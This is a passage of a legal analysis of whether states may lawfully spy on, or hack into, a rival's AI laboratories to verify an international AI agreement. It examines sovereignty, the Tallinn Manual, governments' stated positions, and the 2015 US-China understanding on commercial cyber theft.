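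Terry (2020) thinks we should ask whether a particular operation is compatible with international law, and that asking whether espionage itself is lawful obscures this issue. He concludes that peacetime operations, traditional or digital, are usually clearly unlawful. That seems too strong for intelligence collection as a whole, much of which happens outside the target's territory, but he is right to focus on particular operations. In the 1960 debate, Poland's delegate agreed with his French colleague that international law had never concerned itself with peacetime espionage, and without contradicting himself called the U-2 flight a drastic breach of treaty obligations and a violation of sovereignty.

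On this approach, interception probably doesn't breach any rule that protects the rival, but the on-site operation almost certainly violates the rival's sovereignty. The legality of the other three test cases depends on whether reading a server from abroad counts as entering the country where the server is located.

### Whether practice has created an exception

Many scholars argue that customary law now permits spying that would otherwise violate sovereignty or diplomatic law. Customary law forms when states generally follow a practice and accept it as law. These scholars note that almost all states spy and seldom call each other's spying illegal.

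The broadest version of the argument is that custom permits all spying, because states accept intelligence work as an "inherent" attribute of the modern state (Demarest 1996, *Espionage in International Law*). Ashley Deeks, an American law professor, argues that states were spying before, during and after the period in which the customary rules on sovereignty developed, so it is doubtful that they ever meant those rules to prohibit it. If she is right, the rules never covered spying, and nobody needs to prove an exception.

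Plenty of evidence shows that peacetime spying is widespread. Nicaragua counted 996 American overflights in ten months of 1984, and foreign submarines reportedly violated Swedish waters at least 93 times between 1962 and 1980. After Edward Snowden leaked documents on American surveillance in 2013, Bernard Kouchner, a former French foreign minister, admitted that France eavesdropped too and that "everyone is listening to everyone else".

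Navarrete and Buchan object that most of this practice is secret, and that secret acts cannot create customary law. Custom develops when one state claims that it may do something and others accept or reject the claim. They cannot respond to an act they don't know about. The International Law Association, a body of legal scholars and practitioners, likewise concluded in 2000 that acts do not count as practice if they are not public.

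The secrecy objection has limits, since Navarrete and Buchan accept that a secret act can count once it comes to light, and much spying has. Some states also authorize spying in published laws. In 2015, partly in response to the Federal Court's ruling, Canada amended its statute so that judges could approve surveillance abroad "without regard to any other law, including that of any foreign state". But only a few states, most of them liberal democracies, have passed such laws. The Canadian wording also suggests that the legislators expected a conflict with other law and chose to override it, not that they believed the surveillance was lawful.

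A bigger problem for the customary argument is that states caught spying almost never claim a legal right to do it. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the ICJ indicated that a new exception to an established rule requires a state to assert a new right and other states to share that view in principle. States caught spying instead deny it, refuse to confirm or deny it, or call it an accident, as the Soviet Union did in 1981 when one of its submarines ran aground in a restricted Swedish military area. A member of the UN's International Law Commission remarked in 1984 that everyone was engaged in spying "but everyone denied it".

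Christian Herter, the American secretary of state, came closest to an open claim after the Soviets shot down the U-2. He acknowledged the flights and defended them as a protection against surprise attack. Poland accused him of turning a violation of international law into official policy. Herter later told a Senate committee that "all espionage is a violation of sovereignty". He conceded more than he needed to, since satellites and ships can spy without entering anyone's territory. His concession also counts against Deeks's argument, because the United States had the most to gain from a narrow view of sovereignty and did not take one.

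According to *Surveillance from Space*, a Cold War analysis in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the United States claimed a legal right to know about warlike preparations inside a closed society and used it to justify surveillance satellites. The Soviets rejected the claim at the time, and even if they had accepted it, it would not have covered spying inside another state.

Stone's answer to the argument from silence was that governments avoid justifying their spying because the subject is awkward, much as friends avoid discussing something one of them does when talking about it would be of little use. Navarrete and Buchan reply that governments talk readily when they think they are in the right. For instance, Britain repeatedly told the Security Council in 1960 that reconnaissance from international airspace was permissible, and American officials described a Russian spy ship off the US coast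 in 2017 as lawful.

This reply is persuasive but not conclusive. A government might keep quiet about an agent inside a ministry even if it thought his work was legal, because discussing him could expose him, whereas a ship offshore is visible anyway. That would explain the silence, but a government that has said nothing has still not claimed a right, and the burden of proof is on whoever asserts the exception.

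Victims' silence is also ambiguous, because a state may fail to protest if it does not know about the spying or if it does the same. After the Snowden leaks, Brazil, Mexico and China said that American surveillance had breached international law. Sander notes that only a small minority of affected states said this, and that some of them reportedly ran similar programs. After hackers took personnel records from the US government between 2013 and 2015, the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, said that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did".

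*Shades of Grey* (Broeders and Kavanagh, 2023) describes a general understanding among states that international law permits intelligence gathering, but adds that states increasingly contest it. This understanding makes lawsuits and sanctions less likely, but it is weak evidence of a legal exception for spying, and the case for such an exception seems to fail at present.

### Whether usefulness makes spying lawful

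A defender of spying to verify a treaty could appeal to its purpose instead of to customary international law. Baker (2003) makes the most relevant version of this argument in *Tolerance of International Espionage*, where he maintains that international law neither endorses nor prohibits espionage but leaves it available as a tool that helps states cooperate.

Baker starts with the limits of ordinary verification. Inspectors often arrive on a schedule, which gives the host time to prepare. Satellites cannot see inside buildings, and India hid its preparations for a nuclear test by timing the work around the satellites' orbits. A government can also falsify the data it hands over. Baker concludes that states would be unlikely to risk a security agreement unless they could also check on each other covertly. Spying also helps before a treaty is signed, because it shows each side what the other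 wants. And when domestic opposition prevents a government from accepting strict inspections, it can sign a treaty with weak ones and rely on its spies to find what the inspections miss.

This is a plausible account of why governments tolerate spying, and it fits AI agreements well, since much of the relevant evidence is inside buildings and computers. Baker's main example is less convincing. He suggests that effective espionage might have exposed North Korea's secret nuclear program years before 2002, while a diplomatic solution was still possible. But American intelligence about uranium enrichment led US officials to confront North Korea in October 2002, and the 1994 agreement that had frozen its plutonium program collapsed within months. Earlier detection might have led to a better outcome, but the case does not show that it would have.

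Even if Baker is right about the benefits of spying, they do not make it lawful. The U-2 flights, for example, were useful but still violated Soviet airspace. Baker does not really claim otherwise. He aims to explain why states tolerate espionage, and he thinks either recognizing or banning it in a treaty would cause problems.

He does report an argument that the usefulness of spying can make it lawful. States have a right to defend themselves against armed attack, and that right would mean little if they could not find out that an attack was coming. This argument might justify some spying in an emergency, but it is much harder to apply to a suspected breach of an AI agreement, because training a model above an agreed limit is not an armed attack.

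Some lawyers would let consequences count more directly. *Pragmatism and Principle* (Forcese 2016) discusses Michael Reisman and James Baker (not the Baker cited above), who contrast the official "myth system" of international law with the "operational code" that states follow in covert action. They favor judging lawfulness case by case, with attention to consequences and policy. In verification, the spying state would then judge the consequences of its own operation, and its rival would have little reason to accept the verdict.

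Christopher Baker's argument also creates a problem for the claim that hacking is a national technical means. He separates espionage from verification, and writes that arms control agreements authorize technical monitoring but that none "specifically legitimizes espionage". Steven Ratner, a professor at the University of Michigan Law School, takes a different view. According to the school's summary, he says that international law explicitly allows some spying, such as checking that states are obeying treaties. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as spying. If satellite photography counts, the SALT agreements did allow spying, but only where it was otherwise lawful. Roland Stanger, who edited the 1962 collection, called espionage "simply covert, unauthorized inspection". On that description, a spy may look for the same evidence as an inspector, but without permission.

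### Timor-Leste v. Australia

The ICJ came close to ruling on espionage in 2014. Timor-Leste had begun an arbitration to invalidate a 2006 treaty with Australia on sharing oil and gas revenue, alleging that Australian agents had bugged its government's offices during the 2004 negotiations. In December 2013, Australian intelligence officers searched the Canberra office of a lawyer advising Timor-Leste and took documents and electronic data, including correspondence about the arbitration. Timor-Leste asked the ICJ to declare the seizure unlawful and order the return of the material.

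On March 3, 2014, the court issued provisional measures, temporary orders that protect a party's rights until it decides the case. It ordered Australia to keep the material under seal and ensure that nobody used it to Timor-Leste's disadvantage. It also ordered Australia not to interfere with communications between Timor-Leste and its legal advisers about the arbitration, future maritime boundary negotiations, or related proceedings.

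At this stage Timor-Leste had to show only that the rights it asserted were plausible. The court found it plausible that the sovereign equality of states gives a state the right to conduct arbitration or negotiations without interference from the other party, including the right to communicate confidentially with its lawyers. Sander describes the order as resting on a plausible violation of Timor-Leste's sovereignty. That is fair as long as "sovereignty" does not mean control over territory, since the search took place in Australia.

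The court did not decide whether the alleged bugging was lawful, and Australia would neither confirm nor deny that it had happened. The court also did not reach a final decision on the seizure. Australia returned the material in May 2015, and Timor-Leste withdrew the case the following month.

The order is therefore a weak precedent on spying in general, but it shows that a state could infringe another's rights by taking information without entering the other's territory. In an AI agreement, the clearest parallel would be stealing a rival's legal advice during a dispute over compliance. Copying a cluster's job records would be further from what the court considered.

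### A liberty without a duty to allow it

Lubin offers the most promising legal basis for spying to check compliance. He argues that states have a right to spy in peacetime because the international order could not function without intelligence. Treaty obligations and collective security, for example, depend on states knowing what others are doing. He recognizes two legitimate purposes: protecting national security and promoting international stability and cooperation. Checking an arms agreement could serve both. Spying to benefit a company would be an abuse of the right, which is a problem for the case of model weights.

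However, the right to spy that Lubin describes is only a liberty, in the sense used by the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld. Hohfeld distinguished a liberty from a claim, which places a duty on someone else. A person with only a liberty does no wrong by acting, but nobody has to let them succeed. For example, two people who see a coin on the pavement are each at liberty to pick it up, and neither has to stand aside for the other. Spying in wartime has a similar status, since the Hague Regulations of 1907 allow armies to gather information about the enemy but also allow the enemy to put captured spies on trial and punish them.

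Lubin's view is contested, and it is hard to reconcile with the evidence that customary law makes no exception for spies who enter another state's territory. Even if he is right, spying is only tolerated, so the target may still arrest the agent, encrypt its files or shut the intruder out.

The SALT wording could turn a state's liberty to spy into a claim against obstruction, but only if the method is a national technical means and its use is consistent with "generally recognized principles of international law". Those principles include respect for territorial sovereignty and sovereign equality, so an operation can violate them even though no rule specifically bans spying. An operation that respected them would meet the legal condition, but the duty not to obstruct it would still have to come from the treaty.

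## Whether remote intrusion violates sovereignty

An intelligence officer who walks into a foreign laboratory without permission has entered the country, but it is much less clear whether he enters it by reading the laboratory's servers from a desk at home. If he does, the intrusions in the log and weights cases probably violate the rival's sovereignty, and the SALT wording cannot protect them. Governments have given conflicting answers, and most of the legal debate starts from one book.

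### The Tallinn Manual

The *Tallinn Manual* is an attempt by a group of lawyers to state the international law that applies to cyber operations. Its sponsor, the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), is a research center in Tallinn, Estonia, that took up the project after cyberattacks on the country in 2007. The first edition covered armed conflict, and the second, published in 2017, added the law of peacetime.

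Jensen (2017), who belonged to both groups of experts, describes in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* how they worked. The first group was mostly Western, and after criticism the organizers of the second recruited members from China, Japan, Thailand and Belarus. All the experts had to agree on a rule before it went into the book, and a commentary under each rule records their disagreements. The Dutch government also arranged meetings at which more than fifty states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, commented on drafts.

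*Tallinn Manual 2.0* has no legal force. Its introduction describes it as "only" an expression of the experts' opinions, and CCDCOE states that the manual does not represent its own views or those of NATO or any government. The manual is influential because it is detailed and government lawyers use it, but where states disagree with the experts, the states' views count for more.

CCDCOE launched a project to write a third edition of the Tallinn Manual in 2021 and invited comments on how the rules should change in light of state practice. Michael Schmitt, an American law professor who led the earlier editions, directs the project. Just Security's profile of Marko Milanovic, the other general editor, still describes it as ongoing. When the second edition came out, Schmitt told Jensen that the part on sovereignty was the most likely to change within five years, because he thought states would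 need to clarify their positions.

Rule 4 of the Tallinn Manual's second edition reads: "A State must not conduct cyber operations that violate the sovereignty of another State." *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (Schmitt and Vihul 2017) explains that the manual's experts saw two ways for a state to break this rule: infringing another state's territorial integrity, or interfering with or taking over functions that belong to its government, such as running elections or collecting taxes. On territorial integrity, the experts agreed that a remote operation breaks the rule if it causes physical damage or forces the victim to make physical repairs, such as replacing hard drives, to get a system working again. They could not agree about milder effects.

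Rule 32 covers peacetime espionage. The experts agreed that cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, but that "the method by which it is carried out may do so", as quoted in The Cipher Brief's *A Reference for Cyber Operations*. Most of them concluded that a state does not violate sovereignty by copying data from abroad if it damages nothing. The majority also thought that the seriousness of the loss made no legal difference, while a few thought that remotely stealing something like nuclear launch codes would violate sovereignty.

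The experts were stricter about agents physically present in the target country. Most thought a state violates sovereignty if its agent carries out cyber espionage there. Their commentary gives the example of an agent who uses a USB drive to put malicious software into a computer. According to CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage*, a minority would have excused some of this because they believed states had accepted an exception for espionage.

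On the majority view, an intelligence service acts lawfully if it copies a cluster's job records over the internet, but unlawfully if it gets the same file through a device on the laboratory's wall. Schmitt and Vihul defend this distinction by arguing that remote espionage is a less severe incursion. Some critics think that sovereignty prohibits neither operation, and others think that it prohibits both.

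### A rule or a principle

The first group of critics holds that sovereignty is a principle of international law but not a rule that a state can break. The main statement of this view is *Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber* (2017), by Gary Corn, then the senior legal adviser at US Cyber Command, and Robert Taylor, a former Defense Department lawyer. They argued that sovereignty is the reason for the rules against using force and against intervening in another state's affairs, but that only those rules bind states. On this view, a cyber operation that involves neither force nor coercion is lawful, though a careful government should still take the other state's sovereignty into account.

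They argued that states have worked out separate regimes for airspace, the sea and outer space, but not yet for computer networks. They also argued that the court judgments mentioning violations of sovereignty mostly concerned a substantial military presence or control of territory, which is very different from sending a few packets of data. In practice, they said, a binding rule might stop the United States from disrupting terrorists' servers abroad or carrying out essential espionage.

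Schmitt and Vihul replied that the ICJ has treated sovereignty as a rule. In 1949 it held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping mines in Albanian waters, and in 2015 that Nicaragua had violated Costa Rica's by digging channels and stationing troops on its territory. The court did not base either finding on unlawful force or intervention. The court's job is to decide whether a state has committed a specific wrong, so it is hard to see what these findings meant if violating sovereignty is not a wrong.

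Spector (2017), in *In Defense of Sovereignty, in the Wake of Tallinn 2.0*, adds violations of sovereignty that involve no large military presence: flying an unarmed aircraft over a country without permission, sending a police officer across a border just to question somebody, and sending weapons inspectors into another state without its consent. The last is close to hacking into a laboratory to check compliance with a treaty.

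These examples seem to settle the argument about physical entry, but less so the one about hacking, because in each example a person or vehicle crossed the border.

Jensen takes an intermediate position. He argues that sovereignty works differently in different domains, depending on what states have found practical. He quotes a 1999 Defense Department paper on how the law of the air took shape around the First World War, when everyone had seen what military aircraft could do, and became very restrictive, while the law of space took shape when satellites looked harmless and nobody could stop them. Jensen thinks that states have so far treated cyberspace more permissively, and that their practice does not rule out operations on foreign networks that do not interfere with government functions.

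Wheatley, in *Election Hacking, the Rule of Sovereignty, and Deductive Reasoning*, reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. He doubts that anyone can infer a rule of sovereignty for cyberspace from what states do and say, because they differ so much. But he thinks a lawyer can deduce one from what it means to be a sovereign state. His rule prohibits cyber operations carried out on another state's territory, but it prohibits remote operations only if they usurp the functions of that state's government.

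### Trespass without damage

The second group of critics thinks the Tallinn majority was too lenient. Terry (2024) argues in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* that copying data from a server in another country always violates that country's sovereignty, even if it does no harm.

His argument has three main steps. Under the *Lotus* judgment, a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. A hacker who breaks into a server and copies its files is acting where the server is, even if the hacker is somewhere else. And the intrusion need not cause damage, because physical trespass has never required any. An aircraft that flies over a country without permission, for example, usually harms nothing. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in early 2023, American officials did not claim that it had damaged anything, but they still called its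 presence "a clear violation of our sovereignty".

Terry also argues that general rules of international law apply to new technology until states agree otherwise, which is how the ICJ approached nuclear weapons in 1996. Anyone proposing a threshold of harm for cyber espionage must therefore show that states have created one, and Terry thinks they are too divided to have done so.

He is right that physical trespass can violate sovereignty without causing damage, and the balloon is an awkward precedent for the United States in particular. His step from physical trespass to hacking is weaker. The balloon was in American airspace, whereas a hacker and his equipment stay at home. The hacker does cause a foreign machine to do something, but so does anyone who opens a foreign website. Hacking differs because the intruder lacks permission, but that permission normally belongs to the company that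 owns the server, so an intruder can wrong the company without necessarily wronging the state.

Terry answers that in many countries the government's own agents would need a court order to get the same data, which suggests to him that taking it is an exercise of governmental power. According to Jensen, the Tallinn experts accepted something similar for the police. They thought that investigators need the foreign state's consent, or some other authorization in international law, to take data from a foreign server if the data is not meant to be available in the investigators' own country. So on the majority's view, a detective may violate international law by copying a file that a spy could copy without violating it.

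The distinction makes sense if the wrong lies in claiming legal authority on another state's territory, since only the detective claims it. But it creates a problem for hacking as verification. To come within the SALT clause, the intruding service has to say that it is checking compliance with a treaty. The more it acts like an inspectorate, for example by passing the records to a treaty body as grounds for a formal inspection, the more its operation looks like an inspection without consent. Ordinary spying is easier to defend under the law of sovereignty, but it has a weaker claim under the treaty.

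A remote intrusion to check treaty compliance arguably violates sovereignty by usurping the target government's functions, even if it damages nothing. But this argument has limits. Satellites also check compliance, and nobody thinks they usurp the functions of the governments they observe. And a government can still license and inspect its own laboratories after a rival has copied their records.

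A border crossing sometimes has to cause harm before it violates sovereignty. Spector suggests that the law on other intangible intrusions, such as pollution that drifts from one country into another, may be instructive. The authority he cites describes pollution that causes "appreciable damage". If data traffic is more like drifting smoke than a low-flying aircraft, some threshold of harm would be normal. Neither comparison is close enough to settle the question, so the answer depends on what states say and do.

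### What governments have said

Britain is the clearest supporter of the view that sovereignty is only a principle. In May 2018 its attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said he was not persuaded that the principle of sovereignty prohibits any cyber activity beyond what the ban on intervention already covers. Suella Braverman, a later attorney general, took the same position in May 2022. Britain has had little official support. When NATO's doctrine for cyberspace operations treated sovereignty as a binding rule in 2020, Britain added a reservation.

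The American position has changed over time. Under President Obama, by Terry's account, the United States accepted that violating sovereignty is unlawful. In March 2020 the Defense Department's general counsel, Paul Ney, said his department's view had similarities with Britain's. He argued that many states had kept silent about publicly known intrusions into foreign networks, so they could not have agreed on a general ban. He also said that international law does not prohibit espionage in itself, "even when it involves some degree of physical or virtual intrusion into foreign territory". His wording would cover both the on-site case and the log case.

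The United States took a more cautious position in a 2021 statement to the UN. It accepted that a cyber operation on another state's territory could sometimes violate international law, even without force or intervention. But it said that remote operations are not unlawful in themselves, and that this is clearest when they have minimal effects or none. An intelligence service that quietly copied a log could rely on this position, though the statement does not specify which effects would be too great.

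Germany's position of March 2021 is closer to that of the Tallinn majority. It treats sovereignty as a binding rule but does not count negligible physical effects, or impairments below a certain level, as violations. Terry lists the Netherlands, the Czech Republic and Canada among the other states that support a threshold.

In 2019 France took the position that any cyberattack by a state on French digital systems breaches French sovereignty. Terry reads this position, and Iran's, as rejecting any requirement of harm, though "cyberattack" might suggest something more destructive than copying data. Both states run substantial cyber operations of their own, so this view is not limited to likely victims.

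The African Union made the strongest statement against remote copying in early 2024. Its Peace and Security Council adopted a common position that a state violates sovereignty by gaining unauthorized access to computer infrastructure on another state's territory, even if it does no harm. Terry takes this to be the view of all 55 member states, which may overstate its weight somewhat. Speaking for the African Group at the UN in July 2026, Nigeria said that the document reflects Africa's collective perspective but that stating legal positions remains "the sovereign prerogative of each state". South Africa said at the same meeting that its position was still developing. Still, no comparable group of states has endorsed the opposite view so directly.

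China and Russia do not seem to have said plainly whether copying data remotely violates sovereignty. Terry infers from their objections to the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, that they think it does. Article 32(b) of the treaty lets one state's investigators obtain data stored in another state without asking that state's government, if a person entitled to disclose the data agrees. China and Russia called this a violation of sovereignty, so they should object even more to access without that person's consent.

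This is a reasonable inference, but Article 32(b) is about police work, and both countries conduct cyber espionage on a huge scale. Russia has also said that existing international law does not apply automatically and in full to the digital world, so it is harder to assume that Russia would apply the old rule on trespass there unchanged. The inference is stronger for China because it fits China's 1996 declaration, which treated espionage as an abuse of verification.

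### The positions of 2025 and 2026

The UN has discussed these questions for two decades without settling them. A working group open to all members finished in July 2025 with a report that added little new, according to *UN Norms* by RUSI, a British defense think tank. RUSI also notes that UN negotiations routinely leave out espionage because the major powers do not want to discuss it. The working group's permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, held its first substantive session on July 20–24, 2026, as EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* reports. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, scheduled meetings of the Global Mechanism's smaller thematic groups for December 7–11.

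The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript, records the July debate on international law. A group of 33 states, including Brazil, Egypt, France and Germany, put sovereignty and non-intervention first on a list of five topics for further work. Britain cited its detailed public statements on intervention, countermeasures and the use of force, but did not mention sovereignty. China called for respect for sovereign equality and non-interference, and supported discussion of a new treaty based on a Russian proposal.

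Two of the speeches are directly relevant to the dispute about copying. Israel said that states should not presume that rules developed for physical domains apply in the same way to cyberspace, whereas Terry presumes that they do. Brazil said that nobody can treat a state's failure to protest as acceptance. This only partly weakens Ney's argument from silence, because Ney inferred that states had not agreed on a ban, which is a more modest claim than that they had all accepted hacking.

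More governments are publishing their views. South Korea did so in July 2025, and Thailand published its first position the same year. The European Union told the July session that more than 100 states had published positions, individually or through a regional body. But many of these documents are general, and a state can affirm sovereignty in cyberspace without addressing espionage.

The best recent evidence on Western governments is a survey by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu of the CCDCOE, which covers NATO members' positions up to early 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* summarizes it. Seventeen of the 32 allies had published national positions, and ten more had joined a common EU declaration of November 2024. Most allies treat sovereignty as a rule. Most would also probably find a breach if an operation caused substantial harm on another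 state's territory, but not if its effects were negligible. In cases between these, they consider each operation's scope, scale, impact and severity.

Terry therefore seems right that states have not agreed on an exception for harmless cyber espionage. But they have not clearly agreed that remote copying counts as entering a country's territory either, and without that agreement the general rule does not cover it. The law is unsettled, though it has probably become less favorable to the hacking state since 2017, mainly because of the African Union. Most NATO governments have stayed close to the Tallinn majority.

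### Why copying is rarely intervention

Even Britain accepts that the ban on intervention applies to cyber operations. A state breaks this rule when it coerces another state on a matter the other is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political system or foreign policy. The standard cyber example is changing the vote count in a foreign election.

Lawyers have usually understood coercion as pressure that makes a government do something it would not freely choose. Copying a file exerts no such pressure. As Wheatley points out, the victim of a covert hack often does not know about it, and a government can hardly give in to pressure it has not noticed. In the log case, the rival government makes the same decisions it would have made without the intrusion.

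Using copied material could amount to intervention even if copying it does not. If an intelligence service stole a model's weights and threatened to publish them unless the rival state closed the laboratory, the threat might well be coercive. Using copied records to show that the rival has broken the agreement would be much harder to describe as intervention. A state that has accepted a limit on training runs is no longer free to decide that question alone, so pressure to respect the limit does not interfere in a matter reserved to it.

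Wheatley notes that some wider definitions of coercion cover clandestine hacking. One possible test is whether an operation deprives a state of control over something it is entitled to decide, whether or not the state knows. The theft of model weights is the case most likely to meet this test, because a government may have decided that nobody abroad should have a certain model, and the theft defeats that decision. But any successful theft of a secret defeats a decision to keep it, so under this test nearly all serious espionage would be intervention, and few governments seem willing to go that far. New Zealand told the July 2026 session that states agree coercive cyber operations are unlawful but have not settled when an operation becomes coercive.

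### The test cases under each position

The table covers only whether each operation violates the rival's sovereignty, not whether it counts as intervention. It omits the cloud case because that case also involves the rights of a third country.

| Case | Principle only (Britain) | Rule with a threshold (most Tallinn experts, Germany) | Wheatley's middle view | Any unauthorized access (African Union) |
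|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interception | No breach | No breach | No breach | Probably no breach |
| Log | No breach | No breach if nothing is damaged or disabled | No breach, unless it usurps a government function | Breach |
| Weights | No breach | Probably no breach, though a few experts might disagree | Probably no breach | Breach |
| On-site | Unclear | Breach | Breach | Breach |

The 2021 American statement gives roughly the results in the second column for the remote cases. The service could also use Ney's 2020 speech to defend the on-site operation. The British entry for that case is unclear because Wright was speaking about cyber activity, and a government can reject a special rule for networks while accepting that foreign agents are not allowed to enter its territory.

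Interception is the method least likely to violate sovereignty, but even that is open to dispute. In 2021 Brazil said that intercepting telecommunications violates sovereignty, without limiting this to interception on the victim's territory.

The conclusions about the log and weights cases assume that the intruder changes nothing on the target system. Real intruders usually install software and may alter records to hide the intrusion. Such small changes would probably stay below the threshold for a violation, but Schmitt and Vihul say that espionage becomes unlawful if the spy causes physical damage to conceal his activity. An intruder who accidentally wrecked part of a training cluster could also violate sovereignty.

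Hacking might not be protected under the SALT wording even on the British view, which clears both the log case and the weights case. The wording requires a party to use its technical means consistently with "generally recognized principles of international law", and Britain accepts that sovereignty is a principle. A target could therefore argue that the clause protects only operations that respect sovereignty, even if sovereignty is not a rule anywhere else. The likely reply is that the phrase simply means international law, and that a principle which forbids nothing cannot make an operation unlawful. This reply is plausible, but the United States would have difficulty making it, because the American analysis of the test-ban treaty counted respect for sovereignty among those same principles.

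In an agreement between the United States and China, each side would apply its own view of the law. An American service that copied a Chinese laboratory's job records could cite the 2021 statement and call the operation lawful. China could cite the African Union's position and its own 1996 declaration to argue that the operation violated its sovereignty and that the promise not to interfere did not cover it. Both arguments would have some merit, and the 1972 wording gives no way to choose between them.

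## Private AI companies as targets of commercial and security espionage

The servers in the log and weights cases belong to a company and hold trade secrets that competitors would pay a great deal for, whereas a missile silo belongs to a government and its contents could not be sold on the open market. The United States has argued for more than a decade that a state may spy on a foreign company to protect its own security, but may not steal the company's secrets to help its own firms. Hacking to check compliance with an AI agreement would seem to be permitted under this distinction, but the files taken for that purpose could also help the spying state's own firms.

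### The American distinction

Commercial and security espionage differ in who benefits from the spying, not in who the victim is. The Snowden leaks showed that the National Security Agency had spied on Petrobras, a Brazilian oil company, and Huawei, a Chinese equipment maker. A directive that President Obama issued in January 2014 allowed American agencies to collect foreign trade secrets to protect the security of the United States or its allies, but not to give American companies a competitive advantage. James Clapper's grudging compliment to the hackers who took US personnel records fits the same view, since a government's personnel files are a traditional target for spies.

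In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies. They were the first foreign government personnel the United States had charged with commercial cyber espionage, according to *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the American security company FireEye. The study also quotes an editorial in the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, which said Snowden's leaks had exposed American hypocrisy.

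The editorial had a point, because the distinction suits a country whose companies already lead and so have less to gain from stolen designs than companies trying to catch up. The distinction is also hard to apply where the state owns many of the largest firms. However, Baker and Lubin defend spying because it helps governments understand each other and keep agreements. Passing a stolen design to a manufacturer doesn't help with either, which is a reasonable argument for the distinction.

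### What Obama and Xi agreed in 2015

In September 2015, President Xi made a state visit to Washington as the United States was preparing sanctions over Chinese hacking. The two governments agreed on a rule close to the American position. According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), neither government "will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". The promise includes trade secrets and similar business data, but covers only theft committed "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

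The last phrase excludes security espionage from the prohibition, even when the target is a company. An intelligence service that copied a laboratory's job records to check compliance with a treaty would be taking confidential business information, but without the forbidden intent.

The list of results that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published has the same wording. Its section on trade adds that states "should not" misappropriate trade secrets for commercial advantage by any means, which would also cover an agent who smuggled them out of a building. At the joint press conference, Xi left out the phrase about intent. According to the American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), he said through his interpreter only that neither government would engage in or knowingly support online theft of intellectual property. He was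 probably just abbreviating the written text, though taken literally his statement would also rule out some spying for security purposes.

The two governments also set up a hotline and a ministerial dialogue, which was to meet twice a year to review how promptly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. Neither government got a way to check whether the other was keeping the promise about theft.

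Two months later, at a meeting in Turkey, the leaders of the G20 (2015) affirmed that "no country should conduct or support ICT-enabled theft of intellectual property" with the same commercial intent. (ICT stands for information and communications technology.) According to the Washington Examiner's *G20 leaders get tough on cyber espionage*, Obama said afterwards that the United States had drafted the cyberspace norms the leaders adopted.

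Neither text seems to be legally binding. An agreement can bind states without being called a treaty. In 1994, the ICJ held that the signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia were binding. But Obama and Xi do not appear to have signed a joint document, and each government published its own list. Obama called the result a "common understanding" and said the rules in this area "are not well developed". The G20 statement says what countries "should" do, the word governments usually use when they do not mean to create a legal duty.

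American officials later treated China's 2015 commitment as a political one. In December 2018 the United States charged two Chinese hackers with breaking into companies that manage other firms' computer systems. In *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein said that the hacking violated the commitment. He accused China of breaking American law and departing from "international norms of responsible state behavior", but not of breaking international law.

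### Whether the hacking stopped

Chinese hacking of American companies fell sharply around the time of the agreement, though the agreement was probably not the main reason. FireEye counted 262 successful intrusions by 72 suspected China-based groups between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them into American networks. It recorded more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters story, reported that American security executives and government advisers thought China was keeping its word. The story drew on the same FireEye count, so it only partly corroborates FireEye's findings.

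The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye attributes it to Xi's reorganization of the army, his campaign against officials who used state resources for private ends, public exposure of the hackers, and American pressure. Hickey, a Justice Department official, later drew "a direct line" from the 2014 indictment to the 2015 commitments. American pressure probably contributed to both the decline and the commitments.

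FireEye's count is also a poor measure of commercial theft in particular. It covers intrusions of every kind, into governments as well as companies, and only those that FireEye could see, which depended partly on who its customers were. The count would also have fallen if hackers had become better at hiding. A commentary in Lawfare questioned how far commercial theft had fallen, since FireEye also reported continuing intrusions into corporate networks by thirteen groups after September 2015. The victims included semiconductor firms.

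By 2018 the American government thought China was breaking the agreement. When a reporter asked Rob Joyce of the NSA whether it was, he answered, "We think they are", but added that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015, according to the South China Morning Post. The same month, the US Trade Representative said Chinese cyber theft had grown more frequent and sophisticated since March, as FreightWaves' *USTR* reported. Both statements could be true if hacking fell sharply and then partly recovered. The Trump administration was in a trade dispute with China and had reason to stress violations, but the Council on Foreign Relations notes that several security companies were also reporting new attacks on American firms. In December Britain's foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, made a similar accusation, citing both the G20 statement and a separate Chinese promise to Britain, according to SecurityWeek.

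The 2015 understanding is probably the closest thing to a precedent for an American-Chinese rule on hacking. It may have helped keep commercial hacking down for a couple of years. Its main weakness was that victims could detect a break-in but usually had to guess its purpose.

### Economic espionage in international law

The American distinction has little basis in general international law. CCDCOE reports that several scholars, including experts who worked on *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, see no legal difference between economic cyber espionage and other kinds. They generally judge spying by its method, and copying a file affects a server in the same way whether a military or a car manufacturer receives it.

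The prevailing view is that no separate ban on economic espionage has developed through custom. CCDCOE notes that a UN group of government experts left the practice out of its norms for cyberspace in July 2015. In the later G20 statement, the leaders of the largest economies disapproved of it but did not say it was already unlawful. If the American accusations are right, China's conduct since then does not suggest that it felt legally bound.

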